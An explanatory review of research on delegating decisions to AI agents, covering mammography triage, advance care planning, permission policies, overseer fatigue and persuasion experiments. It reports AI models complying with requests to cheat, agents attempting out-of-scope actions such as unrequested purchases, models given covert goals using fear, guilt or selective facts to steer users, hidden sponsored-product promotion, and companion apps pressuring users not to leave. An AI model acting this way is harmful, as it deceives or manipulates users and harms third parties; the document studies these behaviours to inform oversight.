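*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes an observational study of routine screening in Germany. The AI tagged over half of the examinations as normal, but radiologists still made the decisions. They found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, which gives some idea of what an AI would miss if it decided alone. The AI's warnings about other examinations led radiologists to find 204 cancers. Using the AI only for warnings would have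 kept those 204 detections without the risk of missing the 20, but would have saved no reading.

The threshold a designer sets determines how many cases the AI decides. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated two thresholds with Norwegian records. Letting the AI clear 55% of examinations would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found, or one for every 3,700 examinations cleared. Raising its share to 71% would have missed six more, or about one for every 2,500 additional examinations. The average error rate still looks good at 71%, so a principal considering whether to widen an agent's scope should look at the error rate among the cases she would be adding.

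The right share of cases to delegate may differ between institutions. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews studies of AI systems that clear chest X-rays on their own. The share of X-rays they cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some samples contained far more sick patients than others.

### Average gains that hide losses

A split that reduces total errors can still make some people worse off. Suppose 100 of the 700 emails on which Marta's assistant is confident come from Portuguese clients. It gets 10 of these wrong and only 4 of the other 600, which makes 14 errors on the 700, so the total is still 38. Marta would have made only 8 errors on the Portuguese clients' emails, so these clients are worse off than before she delegated, even though total errors have fallen by more than half. If the assistant passed their emails to her,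 the total would fall to 36, but she would have 100 more emails to read.

In the Spanish trial, the effect of the AI strategy differed by type of imaging. With ordinary digital mammography, it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a picture from several angles, both rates stayed about the same. The overall averages of one extra cancer and seven extra recalls per 1,000 women therefore describe neither group well.

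MASAI's improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Despite its size, the trial has little power to detect harm to small groups. It recorded roughly 175 interval cancers, so a minority making up 5% of the women would account for about nine, and a split of six in one arm and three in the other could easily be due to chance. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a study in a hospital serving disadvantaged patients, states that it was not designed to show whether AI triage narrowed the gaps between groups.

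Retrospective data can partly fill this gap because they are cheaper to collect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service and found no systematic disparities between demographic groups. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones, so a fairness check made at the old threshold would need repeating.

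Results also vary between institutions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading alone and found an average accuracy score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the plausible range for a new screening programme was 0.73 to 0.96. A hospital at the bottom of that range could do worse under an arrangement that helps the average hospital, so hospitals should run their own comparisons before adopting one.

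### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Every result so far relies on a checkable answer, such as a later diagnosis, but many decisions that people might delegate have none. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case, whether doctors should try to resuscitate a patient who can no longer speak for herself. In advance care planning, people record their wishes about such decisions beforehand.

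The researchers built an agent on GPT-4o and held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over. Participants told the agent which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five imaginary scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they chose for or against resuscitation, read the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. The agent used their answers to shape its next recommendation, but it only advised.

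Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but only after reading its reasoning. In nine of those 65, they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched the participant's initial choice in only 56 decisions (75%), which is the better measure of whether it could decide for someone who can't correct it.

The agent's average match of 75% is little evidence that it had learned what distinguished one person from another. The participants' choices, which the paper lists, show that a rule giving everyone the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (71%), although that rule has the advantage of hindsight. The agent's results also varied widely between participants. It matched three of them in all five scenarios and two others in only two scenarios.

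A prediction based on medical prospects can miss the reasons behind a person's choice. One woman chose resuscitation in most scenarios, even though she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that someone had tried. Others said the agent had not accounted for their families' feelings or the cost of care.

The nine reversals could mean that the agent helped people see what they really wanted. One participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling. The reversals could also mean that people were swayed by a fluent argument. One man, who had never heard of advance care planning, accepted the opposite of his own choice three times out of five. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but a trial could do so by randomly assigning participants to read either a well-written case for resuscitation or an equally good case against it. If people tended to endorse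 whichever they read, their agreement would mostly measure persuasion.

A trial of such decisions can also measure how stable people's choices are. A 75% match between the agent's choices and a person's is poor if people would repeat their own answers a month later 95% of the time, but respectable if they would do so only 80% of the time. The trial should also test the people who would otherwise decide. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misjudged patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The agent did slightly better, but it had just received each participant's preferences, so a fair test would give a relative the same information and scenarios.

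These measures show whether an agent would choose as the person would, which is what most people want from a proxy, but not whether the choice was right. For everyday decisions, researchers can ask people later whether they regret the result, and should also ask what they missed by not deciding themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people's views on what to hand over depended partly on how much they valued taking part in the activity. For example, if Marta enjoys choosing restaurants for her clients, she would rather spend the time doing it than have an assistant pick equally good ones.

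## Experiments on how people instruct and supervise AI agents

Most trials of delegation take the principal's instructions as given. But Marta writes her own instructions and answers the assistant's requests for permission, so the outcome depends on her behavior as well as the assistant's.

### Instructions that leave the cheating unsaid

Suppose Marta tells her assistant to get as much of her travel reimbursed as possible. She hasn't asked it to invent a taxi ride, but she may not check closely whether it did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they don't have to ask for dishonesty explicitly. Most used a standard test of honesty in which a participant privately sees ten die rolls and reports each one, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for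 a reported 6.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to report them. One group wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each possible roll. A second group trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples. The reports were all honest in one set, sometimes inflated in another and always 6 in the third. A third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a later experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in plain language.

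| Method | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Explicit rules | about 75% |
| Plain language | about 75%, by their own account |
| Training examples | about 50% |
| Goal dial | about 15% |

Even explicit rules led to more cheating than self-reporting, which the researchers had not expected. A person who tells a machine to report a 6 for every 2 can't claim to have been misunderstood, so some people seem to find cheating easier simply because they don't do it themselves. Vague instructions added a further, larger increase in cheating. The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

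The dial exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because only one of its seven settings asked for full accuracy and a person choosing at random would have been honest only 14% of the time. But the choices were not random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

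That row is closest to Marta's case because she gives her instructions in plain language. Participants classed 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, while independent raters classed 40% that way. In this task, there was no sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. An expenses app with a button marked "maximize my refund" would work more like the dial, however. The stakes were at most 60 cents, so the size of these effects may not carry over to tax returns or expense claims. Other research has found, though, that people who cheat in the die-roll task are also more likely to dodge fares.

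### Agents that cheat on request

Human agents may be more likely than AI agents to refuse dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents, with a bonus for following their instructions, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4. Both carried out honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and people in 42%. The gap remained when each type of agent received instructions written for the other, so it did not depend on how principals word their requests to machines.

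The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and declared their income, and the Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount. People complied with 26% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. In this task, principals did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%.

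An agent that cheats on request stays within its scope, because the principal authorized the cheating. It would even count as perfectly aligned under the capped model. Limits that protect Marta from her assistant therefore do not protect her clients or the tax office, and an agent that served only its principal would need separate limits to protect everyone else.

Köbis and colleagues tested whether reminders could supply such limits. They tried three wordings: a general appeal to honesty, a statement that misreporting this task is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. Each went either into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the principal's message. The ban at the end of the message worked best, cutting the odds of compliance with dishonest requests by more than 99% in the die-roll task and by 94% in the tax task.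 The compliance rate can fall by much less than the odds, since a model that had complied with 98% of requests would still comply with about 28% after a 99.2% cut in the odds. In the tax task, putting the task-specific statement in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

A tax-software company knows what its customers are doing, so it could add a specific ban automatically, but the maker of a general assistant can't write one for every kind of cheating. The researchers tested four models released in 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current models. The findings about people are likely to stay relevant for longer. When principals could pick an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This suggests that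 vendors may have little incentive to build honest agents.

After trying the task both with and without delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. As a simple safeguard, Köbis and colleagues suggest keeping that option open or making it the default. This would do little for work that people delegate because it is tedious or difficult, unlike the short, easy task of reporting ten die rolls.

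### Standing rules and runtime approval

A principal with honest aims still has to decide how closely to supervise. Marta's record of limits combines standing rules with runtime approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares the two. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's goals required. The other seven were out of scope, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

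One group approved or denied every action. A second group used automated review: Claude Sonnet 5 had let eight actions through in advance and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

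| | Runtime approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about out-of-scope actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the type and order of actions, standing rules blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than runtime approval (by 20.1 percentage points) and automated review (by 14.5 points). The difference from runtime approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated review did not (p = 0.068). Participants in all three groups completed most of the required actions. Standing rules did not reliably save time, although they might over a longer period because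 people would set them only once.

The rules blocked little because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, participants were asked to approve 199 of the group's 245 out-of-scope actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead.

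The reason this group approved so many is less clear. "Never" rules had already removed some of the actions participants disliked most, so the remaining requests may have been more acceptable. That can explain only part of the difference. At the runtime-approval group's rate of 40.3%, people would have approved 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 requests, the approval rate would have been 50% instead of 67%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, as if any request that reached them had already passed a check. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, but Yan did not ask them why they approved actions.

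The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because it was small. The results were similar without the added participants, with standing rules blocking 25.0 points fewer out-of-scope actions than runtime approval. But that first sample had only 16 people in the standing-rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 600 times. People may have given up more often when they had to set rules first, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to say yes.

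It is also unclear what should count as a failure. Yan classed an action as out of scope if the day's goals did not call for it, but a person who approves an action has authorized it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which hardly suggests carelessness. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether they would want an assistant to take certain actions. Participants in the standing-rules group later received 56 requests for out-of-scope actions that they had personally said an assistant should never take, and approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have cared less because the money and messages weren't theirs.

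For Marta, choosing "ask" amounts to postponing the decision. That makes sense for nonrefundable hotels, where she can't judge the case in advance. But if she already knows that the assistant shouldn't read her client contracts, "never" protects her better. In the experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two out-of-scope actions and no required ones. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, but they could not have known that it wouldn't block anything required. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would cover, and proposing narrower rules once a pattern appears, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient.

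Even a "never" rule depends on software recognizing what it covers. Yan also built a system in which a language model sorted tools by their consequences, using the tools' descriptions. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. The experiment itself used fixed categories, so these errors did not affect its results. Marta would be safer if her mail service gave the assistant no permission to delete.

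Automated review has a similar trade-off. Claude referred ten actions to participants: all seven that were out of scope and three of the 11 that the user needed. If it had refused all ten itself, it would have blocked the three needed actions along with the out-of-scope ones.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

Yan's participants supervised for only a few minutes, but Marta might supervise for years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervision gets worse with time ("oversight degrades the overseer") because extended use of AI weakens the attention, judgment and knowledge of the task that reliable oversight requires. They also hold that the usual design of AI agents contributes to the problem, so adding a person to the process won't solve it unless the design also supports that person.

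The argument combines two mechanisms that work at very different speeds. Approval fatigue can set in within a day, when a person who has approved many harmless requests stops reading them. Loss of skill takes months or years, as a person who no longer does the work forgets how to recognize a mistake. A break or fewer requests might cure fatigue but would not restore a lost skill.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard reviewer fatigue as a core weakness of approval requests. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that deliberately wear a reviewer down or hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary. Some products already vary supervision with the risk. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required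 the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Yan's results are weak evidence for fatigue. People with standing rules received fewer requests than those who approved everything, but approved more of the out-of-scope ones. They also spent slightly longer on each request (about nine seconds against eight). Because routine actions ran automatically, their requests may have been harder on average, so the times are only roughly comparable. A direct test would place the same out-of-scope request early in the day for some people and late for others, and repeat this over several weeks. If approval rates rose with the number of earlier requests, fatigue would be the likely cause.

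The evidence for loss of skill is also indirect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. This is evidence of misplaced reliance on the tool, and they might have performed as well as ever without it. Neither this result nor the one from the students who gave worse feedback after losing their AI prompts can show whether a skill decayed over time. To find out, researchers would have to test people unaided before and after months of using an agent, and compare them with similar people who worked without one.

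Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the needs of overseers the same priority as the capability of agents. They propose interface features that help people think critically, along with organizational routines that keep their skills in use. Marta, for example, could book every tenth trip herself, which would also give her bookings to compare with the assistant's.

In *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, a commentary by a governance adviser, Neely (2026) accepts the argument but defends approval early in a deployment, when people learn what a system does by reading every output. The danger comes later, when approval has become routine and the volume has grown. Neely would then reduce the number of requests agents send, keep a short list of actions that software never approves automatically, and have a different system make a second check. This fits the case for widening an agent's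 authority in stages, but it depends on someone noticing when approval has become a habit, which occasional planted errors would reveal.

The argument also doesn't imply that people should always be involved in an AI's decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's estimates did slightly worse than the AI alone, and better support for the overseer might not have been worth providing. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals are most useful where the person knows something the agent doesn't, or where a law or a client requires someone to answer for the decision.

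### Analysts and an agent with a preference

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while using the same agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less. Because the study had only 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, it can't show that delegation caused the errors.

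Checking for errors doesn't help when both options are defensible. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this case at Anthropic in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Each used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyze invented data from a farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service for farms, and the analyst had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

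Participants made four analytical decisions: how to measure productivity (crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost), how to compare farms, which farms to cover, and whether to weight them by production. The final recommendation was a fifth decision. A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent favored. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

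Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, where 50% would mean that the agent had no influence, so the coin flip changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

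The effect on the final recommendation is uncertain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to give a recommendation when a coin flip had set the agent to prefer it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A difference this large would turn up in about 7% of such trials even if the agent's preference had no effect (p = 0.069). The data are consistent with no effect and with one about twice the size observed. The agent may also have led some people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of the program's benefit, but the evidence for that is weaker still (23 points, p = 0.110).

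However, the agent could influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The preferences assigned for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This influence is plausible because the cooperative wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and the choice of measure could put the estimate above or below that threshold. But the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not included it in their registered plan.

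Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering analysis after seeing the data. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered theirs after the first 17 of the 50 participants had already started. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to result from a convenient choice of test. It could have mattered for the recommendation, where a different test might have moved the p-value across 0.05, but the researchers reported that result as not significant.

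When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None had guessed that the agent's preferences were assigned. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People asked to explain a choice, such as measuring yield per hectare, normally give a reason without saying where they heard it, and participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that the other participants were hiding the agent's role or had forgotten it.

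People also misjudge how much other people influence them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents with several years of experience as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features. Experience and education did not reliably protect people in Anthropic's trial either. However, about a third of the participants had no more than two years' experience in analysis, and all were new to farming, so veterans working in their own field might be harder to sway.

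### Whether following honest advice is a failure

The analysts' task had no right or wrong options. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that researchers usually define overreliance as accepting advice that turns out to be incorrect, so the definition does not apply here. The trial measures how much the agent influenced people but does not establish whether they should have resisted that influence.

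There is a good case that the analysts behaved reasonably. They knew little about farming, the agent gave them honest arguments, and they had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had decided which method it favored. In ordinary use, an agent's preference would carry some information. Forming an independent view on every choice between two defensible methods also takes time that an analyst could spend looking for mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips don't support that comparison, because they didn't determine which analysts had an agent, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. An analyst who refused all of the agent's help to protect her independence would probably have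 served the cooperative worse.

The case against starts with the possibility that two equally competent analysts with the same data could give the board opposite recommendations because their agents leaned in different directions. The board would take each recommendation as an expert's judgment, even though a coin flip had settled much of it. In a real product, the developer's training or a company's hidden instructions would determine which way the agent leaned, and whoever controlled them would gain real authority over decisions that analysts formally made. A company selling advisory services to farms could have its agent favor measures that make such services look effective, without the agent saying anything false.

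The influence also grows when many people use the same model. When the agent was assigned no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten consultancies used it and agreed, a client might mistake their agreement for ten independent opinions. A shared default also has some advantages. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), human researchers' estimates of the effects of immigration shifted in line with their own attitudes to it, while two AI agents told to hold an anti-immigration view barely changed their estimates. Using an agent could therefore make a result depend less on the analyst's politics, but it could also make everyone's results depend on the same unexamined choices.

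Following honest advice is therefore not a failure in itself, and it is what Marta wants for most of her hotel bookings. It becomes a failure when she doesn't know she has delegated a choice, or when someone else is counting on her to make it independently. The analysts meant to delegate the coding and calculation. Many of them, without deciding to, also let the agent choose what to measure, so that part of the work had no limits and nobody checked it.

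The researchers suggest that agents should make such choices visible, ask for the user's view first, or give the strongest argument for each option. The trial tested none of these remedies. Asking first might not help much, since people who had stated a position still switched more often than not when the agent disagreed. Giving the strongest argument for each option seems more promising, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

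Turner proposes giving the agent written instructions to flag each choice and explain the alternative, and wants analysts to be able to say how different choices would change their conclusions. With four choices of two options each, an agent could run all 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis. If 15 led to the same recommendation, it would hardly matter who had made the choices. If they split evenly, the board would learn that the data don't settle the question, which it could not have learned from a single analyst's report, even an independent one.

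## Experiments and audits on manipulation and emotional pressure

The agent that influenced Anthropic's analysts had instructions to argue honestly. A vendor could instead give an assistant a goal hidden from the user and let it use guilt, fear or false urgency to reach it. Because Marta can lift any of her own limits, an assistant that manipulates her could get around all of them. She therefore needs to know how often AI systems try this and how often it works.

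### Covert goals in policy, finance and health

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. One policy question was whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between a fast-acting supplement with more risks and a gentler one.

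The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one side and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The second chatted with the same model, which had the same covert goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent facts. The third read static cards that favored one side. Comparing the chat groups with the card group therefore measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted material. No group talked to a model without such a goal, so the studies can't separate the effect of the covert goal from the appeal of a conversation.

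Participants could then back their opinion with money by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra $1 or so on their investment strategy, or trading part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started out opposed to the side the model or cards favored.

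| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversation had its largest effect in finance, the only subject where it clearly changed what people did with money. But participants were staking the money on the strategy they had just chosen, so the increase may show that talking to the model made them more confident, rather than that their money followed the model's preference. On policy, the difference in donations could be due to chance, although both versions of the model persuaded more people to sign a petition (about 40%, compared with 34% with the cards).

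On health, the model with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at changing minds, and worse at strengthening existing preferences. This doesn't show that people are hard to steer about their health, because participants found the model repetitive on this subject and rated it less knowledgeable than on the others. The cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

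Results differed between countries for every outcome in every subject. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their opinion and to donate. Indian participants were more likely than either to act and to spend money on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. However, these tests pool all three study groups, including the people who read cards, so they don't show where the AI had the most influence.

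### Why reading transcripts is not enough

In the policy studies, a language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning an out-group. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The share of people who changed their minds was almost the same in both conditions, with no detectable increase in efficacy when Gemini was told to manipulate.

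One likely reason is that a model can persuade people by choosing true facts that all favor one side, which none of the eight techniques covers. Some techniques may also put people off. Beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting. The efficacy measure also counts every change of mind, including those made for good reasons.

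The mismatch between how often the model used manipulative techniques and how well it changed minds is less well established outside policy. In health, the version told to manipulate changed the minds of 55% of opponents, compared with 41% for the other version. The researchers didn't count manipulative techniques in health or finance, so it is unclear whether manipulation caused the difference. Participants also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable about health, which may be why it persuaded more of them.

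Suppose a vendor shows Marta that its assistant used manipulative language in only 1% of replies. That figure is useful, but she can't tell from it whether people who use the assistant end up in more expensive hotels. To find out, the vendor would have to compare their choices with those of similar people who booked without the assistant. Even then, data on choices can't show whether the assistant changed people's minds by fair means.

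Transcript tests can also misjudge a model's propensity to manipulate. The model that checked the replies judged 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. When language models played the participants, Gemini's rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, more than twice those with real people. An automated test can therefore overstate that propensity, and it does not measure whether people give in.

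### Steering purchases, savings and donations

Shopping is closer to what Marta delegates. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog of about 5,500. Software randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

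| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The models rarely made outright false claims. They praised the sponsored books, but users were most likely to choose one when the model played down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. If Marta's assistant did this, everything it said about each hotel might still pass a fact-check.

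People also stood by their choices. When offered $1 instead of the book, participants in every group kept the book at similar rates. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Perhaps most of the books were good enough. Participants' satisfaction is still weak evidence of good advice, because they never found out how much they would have liked the books the model played down. A hotel or pension involves much more money than an e-book, so people might examine advice about those more closely.

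In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to the final portfolios, so if one recommendation put 30 percentage points more of the balance into risky products, the people who saw it would end up with about 11 points more. Their portfolios did not earn detectably more for the risk they took.

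There was no hidden motive behind either recommendation, and the experiment took place in spring 2024, so both models are now old. But a vendor with a motive could recommend whichever defensible portfolio paid it more, without using manipulative language. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the justification was poor, but this tendency offers little protection against a biased assistant with good arguments.

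Trust alone may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT, some to another participant and some to nobody. Participants found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

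Nobody had told the AI to push for a particular amount. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It had adapted to the people it was talking to, so its answers to the direct question poorly predicted its advice. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, so Marta's sense of whether her assistant is manipulating her may partly reflect how often it agrees with her.

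### Pressure at the moment of leaving

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, can put emotional pressure on people who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They held 200 conversations on each app, said goodbye after four exchanges and classified the app's reply.

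GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these 1,200 conversations and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, so only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract describes the farewells as real. The reported rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which gave no manipulative replies. The other five apps gave 374 manipulative replies in 1,000 conversations, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Including Flourish, the rate was 31%. Every conversation was short and started from scratch, so the audit shows how the apps behave by default, but not how they treat someone who has confided in them for a year.

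The table lists the six tactics. Its third column comes from the audit and adds up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last two columns come from separate experiments with US adults.

| Tactic | What the reply conveys | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
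| Emotional neglect | The companion will suffer alone | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | The user owes an answer first | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Something is worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | The user isn't allowed to go | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The conversation simply continues | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | | | 0.23 | 46 |

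In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. They then said goodbye, received one of the replies at random, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply was a version of "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People stayed for 98 seconds after it, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times also comes from this reply. That figure looks so large because hardly anyone writes another message after a neutral goodbye.

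Participants said goodbye because De Freitas and colleagues told them to, so some may have been happy to carry on. But the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

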